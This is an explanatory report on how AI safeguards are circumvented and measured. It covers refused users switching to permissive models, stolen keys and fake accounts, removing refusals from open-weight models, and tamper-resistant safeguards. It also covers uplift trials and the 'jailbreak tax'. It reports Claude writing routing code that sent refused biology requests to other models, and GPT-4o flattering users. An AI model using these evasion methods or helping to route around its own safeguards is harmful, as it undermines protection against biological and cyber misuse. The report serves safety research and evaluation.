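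Anthropic has an interest in how people see this dispute, since the companies it accuses are its competitors. *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) links the dispute to how well Anthropic can defend its lead as it prepares to sell shares. Anthropic has also asked the US government for help, and existing export controls don't cover distillation. Its own record on other people's material is mixed. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books.

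Outsiders can't check the account records behind Anthropic's figures, and the figures have changed. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic earlier attributed 28.8 million exchanges from April to June to Alibaba, made through about 25,000 fake accounts. The September figure is 151 million for May to July. The campaign may have grown, or Anthropic may have found traffic it had missed. If Anthropic had missed traffic, the first count was far too low, and the September totals for the other companies may be too low as well.

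### Moving to a model that will answer

A provider usually can't tell whether someone it has refused goes to a competitor, but Anthropic says it saw Zhipu do so. Zhipu wanted to copy leading models' hacking skills and began with Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. Fable's additional safeguards made the results worse, and Zhipu gave up on it. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they thought these had weaker safeguards.

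The safeguards on Fable worked, and a jailbreak test that found this would have been correct. But Zhipu continued the project with the other company's model and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic doesn't say how much worse the substitute was, so readers can't judge how much the safeguards achieved.

A platform for life scientists automated the same kind of switch. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application was for research at a military research institute, and the work could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated and found that the classifier had blocked every related exchange. It also found the platform behind the requests, which served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

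The platform sent its traffic through the United States to hide its origin, and used a service that doesn't retain the content of requests. Its developers also bought access to Claude from resellers for their own programming. They knew their customers disliked Claude's refusals, so they added a fallback to a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with other companies to take down the relays. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The developers then changed the software to send biology questions to more permissive models. To check this, they wrote an automated test that sent prompts Claude normally rejects and failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code because the developers had described the job as reducing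 unnecessary refusals.

A fallback model can make a safeguard less effective. Suppose a platform's users make 100 requests that the strong model should refuse. It refuses 95, but a permissive model answers 76 of those, so the users get 81 answers in all. A red team that tests only the strong model would report an attack success rate of 5%.

However, the users care about correct answers. If the strong model is right 90% of the time and the permissive one 40%, users get about 35 correct answers (5 × 0.9 + 76 × 0.4), compared with 90 if the strong model had answered everything, so the safeguard cuts their correct answers by 61%. If the permissive model is right 85% of the time, they get about 69, a cut of only 23%. As in the weakest-link model, the safeguard is less effective when the alternatives are better.

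### The researcher who stayed on weaker models

In May 2026, Anthropic found another researcher, in a country it doesn't serve, who was planning work on a dangerous virus. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with models from Anthropic's weakest class, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic attributes this to its classifiers, which block such research on its stronger models. It estimates that Claude mostly gave clerical help with data analysis and study planning, and helped much less than a stronger model could have.

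The researcher moved to Haiku 4.5 after Anthropic deprecated Sonnet 4. That fits this explanation, since someone free to choose would probably have taken a stronger model. But Anthropic doesn't describe any blocked attempts to use one, so price or habit may also have influenced the choice. Anthropic also couldn't see whether the researcher was using another company's model as well.

If Anthropic is right, the same kind of safeguard affected this researcher much more than it affected the platform's customers. The researcher apparently worked alone, while the customers had developers who found them another model and automated the switch. Average displacement would then depend on how many people have access to such a platform, and one good developer can provide access to dozens.

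These people are not proven attackers. Anthropic calls them working scientists and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Research of this kind can also help with vaccines and early warning. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said of the grant application that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the work into a weapon. The cases are evidence of how people get around access restrictions, whatever those people intend.

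In three other biology cases, the classifiers let most or all of the work through. One case involved a reseller's account with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The classifiers worked as designed. Anthropic built them mainly to keep novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not to block expert research that could lead to either a medicine or a poison. Blocking all such research would stop a great deal of useful science.

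Anthropic concludes that it needs to know who its users are, and that it should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to people it has vetted. This suits a company that wants customers to trust its vetting, and it reflects well on the classifiers. But Anthropic is easier to believe when it discloses that a banned operator returned within days and that Claude helped write the software for getting around Claude, because neither admission flatters the company.

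### Where a red team starts

A red team that gets a valid account from the developer skips the step many of these people worked hardest on. That is sensible if the test is only meant to find out whether the model refuses. But the test can't measure how long a stolen key keeps working, what a new fake account costs, or how soon a banned user returns. In the cases Anthropic describes, attackers used one stolen key for about three weeks, a campaign ran on stolen keys for a month, and a banned platform was back within days.

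Better account checks would also need testing. Anthropic can now require users to prove their identity when it suspects resale or use from a country it doesn't serve. That should make fake accounts harder to create, but GTG-50020 had already automated the creation of verified accounts on exchanges and online marketplaces, which also check identity. A jailbreak test wouldn't measure whether Anthropic's checks stop such a person.

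Testing one model at a time also ignores an attacker's ability to switch between models. In their work on combining models, Jones and colleagues define an attacker who has a set of models, chooses one at each step and succeeds if any output achieves the goal. An ordinary jailbreak test is the special case where the set contains one model. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers test their models alongside others and keep doing so after release, since any new model can make an old one more useful to an attacker. Such tests would show how much a model's refusals still hinder someone who can fall back on another model.

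Some operators use several companies' models for different parts of the same job. In April 2026, a Chinese studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people on its dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Another company's model suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired, and an image model made the profile pictures. Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic found that no single conversation revealed the fraud.

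An operator can also use a guarded model to build a system that runs without it. The Next Web describes a surveillance system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic believes the builder, who used Claude to do the software engineering, was a consultant to the country's intelligence service. The finished system used models running on its operators' own machines, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the builder's account.

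## Altering open-weight models

Monitoring and account bans don't work against someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine, as with the surveillance system in Mali. Any filter that comes with the model is separate software that the user can leave out. If someone rents a hosted copy, the host may notice misuse, but the user can move to another host or to their own hardware.

Developers also can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

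The only safeguards left are those trained into the model, chiefly its tendency to refuse. These are easy to remove because the model usually still contains the information it refuses to give, so an attacker doesn't have to teach it anything new. A little fine-tuning can stop the refusals, and so can a direct edit that suppresses the internal activity behind them.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of alteration on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Five of the models had defences against alteration. The researchers scored the altered models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered harmful requests, and every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of alteration. They counted only alterations that lowered a model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more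 than a tenth. Without that limit, some models scored higher on harmful requests but may have been too damaged to give much practical help.

Removing refusals may do more damage to the largest models. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, warns that the process is uncertain and often makes these models worse. But an attacker may not need to remove refusals at all. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) met little resistance when it tested the hacking skills of two leading open models in mid-2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

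A low jailbreak rate on the released version of an open model therefore tells us little about the risk from people willing to alter it. Measuring what the model can do once it stops refusing is more useful. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, multiplies a model's accuracy on dangerous chemistry questions by the share of such requests it will answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a small model has 40% accuracy, a large one has 70%, and both answer 5% of requests. They score 2% and 3.5%, so both look safe. If someone alters them to answer 95%, they score 38% and about 67%. FAR.AI found the same pattern in Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, where larger models were more dangerous once their safeguards were removed.

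### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI examined what adversaries could do by altering it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking.

The researchers testing gpt-oss assumed an attacker with technical skill, good equipment for training models, the ability to collect data on harmful subjects, and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The researchers also used OpenAI's best training methods, which an outsider wouldn't have.

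The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them, and its general abilities stayed intact. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it several collections of specialist questions, some of which involved finding errors that another model had inserted in laboratory procedures. For hacking, they gave it a command line and 264 challenges from capture-the-flag contests.

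They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. For biology, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting up tasks. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

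One biology test asked for long written answers about creating biological threats. The released version of gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, the model beat the experts' score of roughly 20%. A red team that tested only the released version would have found that it gave no help.

The altered model did less well at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where it still scored below the experts. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

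The extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking. Its score on professional contest problems rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints. The altered model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches, which are general weaknesses that practice at hacking did little to fix. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional ones. Someone looking for flaws in a private copy of a program could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

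The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI released the model in August 2025, and Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to that decision.

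METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the work and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI ran further training experiments in response to this and other outside advice. Because the training took so many resources, OpenAI asked the outside reviewers to assess its methods and results rather than repeat the experiment.

### The budget and the comparison

A budget of several million dollars is far more than most criminals have and far less than a government could spend, but for this model it seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, which an attacker with much less money could probably do too. Specialised training in hacking achieved very little.

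Whoever alters a model pays for the work, and other people can then use the result for free. If someone spends $1 million and 1,000 people download the altered model, that is $1,000 per user. A tester should therefore consider how much the richest attacker who might share an altered model could spend, even when the main worry is attackers with little money.

A government might do better than OpenAI's researchers, who acknowledge that their training data was limited, that their scaffolding was simple, and that they did not try to restore the dangerous knowledge OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. But a government that could improve on all three might already have its own experts and models, in which case gpt-oss would give it less uplift.

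Wallace and colleagues altered gpt-oss but not the other open models they compared it with. They admit that this underestimates how dangerous those models could become. The bias made gpt-oss look worse by comparison, so it strengthens their conclusion that the release added little risk.

Comparing a new model with the existing ones is the right way to measure what a single release adds. A more basic problem is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose ten developers in turn release a model that scores 3 points higher than the best open model so far. Each can truthfully say its model added little, yet the best score has risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and say that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk. The High threshold does this, provided OpenAI sets it in the right place and doesn't move it.

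The comparison with o3 has a different weakness, because two models with the same score are not equally useful to an attacker. An attacker can fail hundreds of times on a private copy of gpt-oss without anyone finding out. Using a version of o3 without refusals also assumes that the attacker has jailbroken the closed model completely and without effort. Test scores alone therefore can't rule out that a somewhat weaker open model would be the better choice for an attacker.

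### Safeguards meant to survive alteration

Open models would be safer if their safeguards were harder to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa et al. (2025) simulated fine-tuning attacks while training a model so that it would learn to withstand them. They reported that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after hundreds of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment to the model.

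*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) retested this safeguard. Before the attacks, the protected model scored about 25% on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, no better than guessing. In the original tests, two of three fine-tuning attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran the same three attacks five times each, with small random differences between runs. The best run of each attack raised the score above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score. A second safeguard, from another group, failed in much the same way.

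The original results also looked better because the main table averaged the results of 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on one method. If, for example, 26 attacks left the score at 25% and two raised it to 60%, the average would be 27.5%. That would suggest that the safeguard works, but an attacker would use one of the two attacks that succeeded.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a safeguard meant to make it forget dangerous biology. The fine-tuning material contained none of the forgotten information, but the model regained much of its ability to answer the dangerous questions, so the knowledge was evidently still in the model.

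Qi and colleagues accept testing against a limited attacker, provided that the developer is clear about the limits. They give the example of a rating which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Such a rating is useful to a buyer who knows what it covers. A safeguard that survives only certain kinds of fine-tuning could also be useful, for example by preventing an honest user from removing it by accident.

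Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model during training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training and did not measurably reduce the models' other abilities. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about biological threats, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards had withstood.

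However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied information. The attacker in OpenAI's study had both, since the researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web.

OpenAI had also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, roughly halving the amount of text from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar model without this reduction, and found little difference in their knowledge of biology. Half as many documents may still be enough for a model to learn a fact. Casper and colleagues conclude that the results of filtering may depend on how developers do it. They also doubt that filtering will work as well against hacking, because defenders need much of the same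 knowledge as attackers.

### Cheaper kinds of tampering

Most research on durable safeguards assumes that an attacker will fine-tune the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three small open models against methods that need no training, and found that safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning often failed. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found the same for two well-known safeguards, including the one Qi and colleagues had tested. Simple tampering raised the attack success rate from below 10% in most cases to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the safeguard and the test.

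The highest of those figures somewhat favor the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 settings of their main method on each request and counted a success if any worked. But when they chose ten settings in advance, the attack still achieved about 85% of its full success rate on average.

Critics see the same mistake in jailbreak tests of closed models. The researchers who designed these safeguards saw that an attacker could alter the model, which jailbreak tests don't cover. But they tested only fine-tuning, which is a powerful way to alter a model, and overlooked methods that take less effort. Their work was still useful because a safeguard also has to resist fine-tuning, but a model that passes only that test may still be easy to misuse.

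### Fine-tuning a closed model

Some companies also let customers fine-tune closed models. The customer uploads examples, the company trains a private version on its own machines, and the customer uses that version through the API. This kind of fine-tuning can remove refusals too. Companies check the examples for harmful content, but Hossain and colleagues describe ways around the checks, such as mixing a small amount of harmful material into ordinary data.

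A company that offers a fine-tuning service still has more control than the developer of an open model. It can intervene during training, repair the model afterwards, monitor how the customer uses it and withdraw it. A red team testing such a service should therefore act as a dishonest customer to find out whether the altered model answers forbidden requests and how soon the company notices, since a jailbreak test of the original model would not show either.

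### How much an attacker gains from an open model

Unaltered open models often answer harmful requests. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports a September 2026 test in which the AI company Scale AI sent 1,849 human-written prompts about hacking to six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of attack and 20 ways of persuading a model to help. Another model graded the answers and marked an answer as a violation if it was suited to attack and specific enough to act on.

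| Model | Share of prompts that produced a violation |
|---|---|
| Leading open-weight model | 44% |
| Every closed frontier model | under 16% |
| Best two closed models | under 1% |

The open model therefore gave about 810 usable answers, while the best two closed models each gave fewer than 19. Oathout and colleagues do not name the open model. They conclude that attackers refused by a closed model will turn to a more permissive one. The test shows that such a model is available, but it did not measure how many attackers switch.

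The 44% could also understate or overstate the danger. Someone who removed the model's refusals would presumably get more violations, but the judge did not run the code in the answers, so some of it may not have worked. The test also used single prompts, although Oathout and colleagues recommend judging whole conversations because attackers split their jobs across several prompts. Scale AI sells red-teaming services, so it has an interest in showing that models differ, but the judging is unlikely to have produced a difference this large.

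An attacker also cares how good the answers are, and open models are still behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates on its page *Open-weight models* that the gap in hacking ability was six to seven months as of October 2026. AISI's estimate in July was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened since July. In May, Epoch AI estimated an average gap of four months in general ability.

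Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on public questions, even unintentionally, which may explain part of the difference.

A gap of a few months can make a large difference to an attacker. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's AI testing centre, compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the best American models, whose safeguards the testers had switched off. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the American models reached step 28.5. In a test on 41 flaws in the software behind Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the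 best models did so for about 20 of the flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either test.

The gap determines how long a closed model's safeguards can hold back a particular kind of attack. Suppose closed models first become capable of some attack in January, and their safeguards block every attempt to misuse them for it. If open models are six months behind, an attacker can use one for the same purpose in July. From then on, the closed models' safeguards hinder only people who can't or won't use the open one, and in the weakest-link model, altering an open model is the better path. The safeguards would achieve much less with a gap of one month, and would be nearly as good as a permanent barrier with a gap of ten years.

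AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. How long this time will last is hard to predict. In April 2026, two closed models showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured, and AISI cautioned that open models might not catch up at the previous rate.

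Open-weight models can already carry out some attacks. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did so for six releases, for about $1,000 each. A closed model's refusal to do the same work would not have protected Firefox users from anyone able to run GLM-5.3.

Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face turned to the open model GLM-5.2 during the July 2026 break-in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Both may be right, since a company with skilled engineers can benefit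 from an open model that also makes a hospital less safe.

### Evidence that criminals alter models

The clearest evidence that criminals use altered open-weight models comes from image generation. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This shows that offenders will use altered models on a large scale when the models produce what they want.

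There is much less evidence for language models. Casper and colleagues cite research that identified open models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. They also report that people have published thousands of language models with the safeguards disabled, but this shows only that such models are easy to get. Many of their users may be researchers, hobbyists or writers who are tired of refusals.

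It is also unclear how many criminals would need to fine-tune a model themselves. The operator in the Talos logs who switched to an uncensored model could have used one that somebody else made. Others had little reason to switch, because their lies were enough to get closed models to comply. Criminals who fine-tune models can work in private, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that few do so.

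None of these examples resembles the attacker in OpenAI's study, who spends millions of dollars training a model to be dangerous. An ordinary criminal is more likely to have a ready-made model that no longer refuses requests and can search the web. Developers who plan to release a model's weights should test that cheaper version as well as the worst case. Wallace and colleagues tested both, reporting results for a version of gpt-oss with only its refusals removed and for versions with specialised training.

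## What novices achieve with and without AI

An attacker who gets past a model's refusals may still be no closer to doing harm. To estimate uplift, researchers compare how well similar attackers with the same goal do with the model and with the best alternative, such as a search engine, a textbook, an older model or an expert.

The choice of alternative can change the result completely. Suppose 1,000 people with the same skills attempt the same harmful task, with these invented results:

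| What they use | Successes per 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| Only what they already know | 2 |
| Textbooks and a search engine | 20 |
| An older open-weight model and a search engine | 28 |
| The new model and a search engine | 30 |
| A willing expert | 200 |

The new model makes people 15 times as likely to succeed as they would be on their own, 1.5 times as likely as with a search engine, and 1.07 times as likely as with the older model. A developer deciding whether to release the new model should compare it with the older one, which attackers already have. A government that wants to know how much AI has added to the danger should compare the new model with the search engine. Few real attackers are limited to what they already know, but a red team that treats every forbidden answer as dangerous in effect assumes that they are.

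An expert would help an attacker more than any of the models, but most attackers can't find an expert willing to help. A state weapons programme that employs several experts might gain little from a model.

Ratios can mislead too. Here, a 1.5-fold uplift over the search engine means 10 more successes per 1,000 people. If 200 of every 1,000 people could succeed with a search engine, the same ratio would mean 100 more successes.

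### Attack plans on paper

Researchers can't let volunteers carry out an attack, so early studies compared written plans. In a RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 15 small teams planned biological attacks, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. The plans made with a model were not significantly more workable (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time.

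RAND concluded that models from summer 2023 did not measurably change the risk of such an attack. Given the models' age, the finding is now mainly of historical interest. It was also limited when it came out, because a comparison of 15 teams can reliably detect only a large difference. Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the results were inconclusive and should guide further research.

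A more recent study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). The researchers recruited people with a little relevant education. For the biological scenarios, participants needed at least one college course in the life sciences but could not have finished a degree in the field. They had to plan attacks that would cause at least 100 casualties.

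One group planned with a search engine, and another had the model from the start. A third group planned with a search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. This design separates the model's help with writing a plan from its help with improving one. But no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from the extra time.

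The experts sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as highly as an expert's teaching, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks. A model can give excellent answers without providing much uplift if people using a search engine write plans that are nearly as good.

### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work, because a good plan is of little use to someone who can't carry it out. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

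The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The available models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use language models. Nobody could ask another person for help, even online.

The models ran without safety classifiers, and the work involved only harmless materials. The trial therefore gives a rough idea of what a novice would gain if safeguards never interfered.

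The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. Together they resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

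The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the table below, a ratio above 1 means the AI group succeeded more often.

| Task | Success rate with AI ÷ success rate without | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
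| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing the virus | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three central tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in success was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, which makes a single significant result less convincing.

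AI also seems to have helped people get further into tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the liquid-measuring exercise into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group reached each step, except the final step of assembling DNA.

### What the null result can exclude

The trial makes a large benefit from these models unlikely. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a gain of 21.6 percentage points. Biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%, a gain of 15 points. The observed difference was −1.4 points, and both expected gains are well above its 95% interval of −9.9 to 6.9.

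A smaller benefit remains possible. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes would have raised the AI group's rate to 7.8%, above the other group's.

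Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it uses far more of the data. AI probably helped a little.

Even a modest uplift could matter if the harm were a pandemic. But laboratory success does not lead directly to an outbreak, since an attacker must also obtain materials, avoid detection and release a dangerous virus. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical finding of fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

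The trial was also easier in some ways than a real attack would be, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to buy their own supplies and worked on simplified tasks. But it may have underestimated how much AI helps. Participants could use the models only during sessions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what went wrong. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, which is what OpenAI tried to produce for gpt-oss.

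### Missing skills and bad advice

The result surprised many experts because models already scored very well on written tests. According to METR (2026), whose researcher helped run the trial, o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Laboratory work may depend on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practising or by watching others. Consistent with this explanation, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and the AI group thought less of AI's help by the eighth week than in the second. The internet group, however, became more confident that AI would have helped them.

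A later analysis suggests that bad advice was also to blame. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported what they and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND had found in the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. Participants in this task had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method before assembling anything.

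The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right pieces. Only 12 of them finished the task, a success rate of 21%, so hands-on skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested both correct and incorrect pieces, and then used the incorrect ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. If those 29 are the proper comparison, the success rate was 41%.

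That figure may overstate how well the rest of the group would have done, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, more than half of the 60 people who requested materials chose incorrectly and could not have succeeded, however good their laboratory work was. Choosing the pieces required only a computer, so a better model could have prevented many of these failures.

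Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle poorly written questions better. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift. That is plausible, but better advice doesn't guarantee better laboratory work, and only another trial can show how much it helps. Four new frontier models came out during this trial, and METR recommends running such trials about twice a year.

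Other researchers at SecureBio doubt that inexperience offers much protection. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support. More than half of the internet group succeeded in growing cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. However, only about 6% of each group completed all three central tasks.

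AI made a much larger difference to work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with internet access answered about 5% of questions correctly, compared with more than 17% for those with language models. On a virology test, the scores were 5% and 28%. Scale AI, which took part in the study, reports that novices with AI beat trained experts on several of the tests.

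The overall 4.16-fold gain reported in the study is a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about 3.4 times as high with AI (17%) as without it (5%), and the novices with AI still got more than 80% of the questions wrong.

### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

These studies measure what people achieve, whereas an attack success rate usually counts forbidden answers. The two can differ because a jailbreak that gets a model to answer may also make the answer worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures this loss of quality.

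It is hard to judge whether bomb instructions are correct without being an expert or building the bomb, so the researchers used questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse multiple-choice biology questions or ordinary maths problems, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they rewrote maths problems to be about subjects such as bombs, which the model refused without special training. They also wrote versions about unicorns and other odd but harmless subjects, to check that strange wording wasn't causing the mistakes.

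The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

Refusals don't count in the accuracy after the jailbreak, which covers only questions the model answered.

The jailbreak tax varied widely. Llama 3.1 70B normally got about 94% of the grade-school maths problems right. One jailbreak, in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the context around the request, had a tax of 91%, which would leave an accuracy of about 8%. Another, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, barely reduced accuracy but got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two jailbreaks worked more than 99% of the time and reduced accuracy by up to 26%.

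Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced the model's accuracy. Ranking jailbreaks by success rate can therefore place one that yields fewer correct answers above one that yields more. Suppose a model would normally answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. Jailbreak A gets 99 answers but has a tax of 90%, which lowers accuracy from 90% to 9%, so about 9 of them are correct. Jailbreak B gets only 20 answers but has no tax, so 18 are correct.

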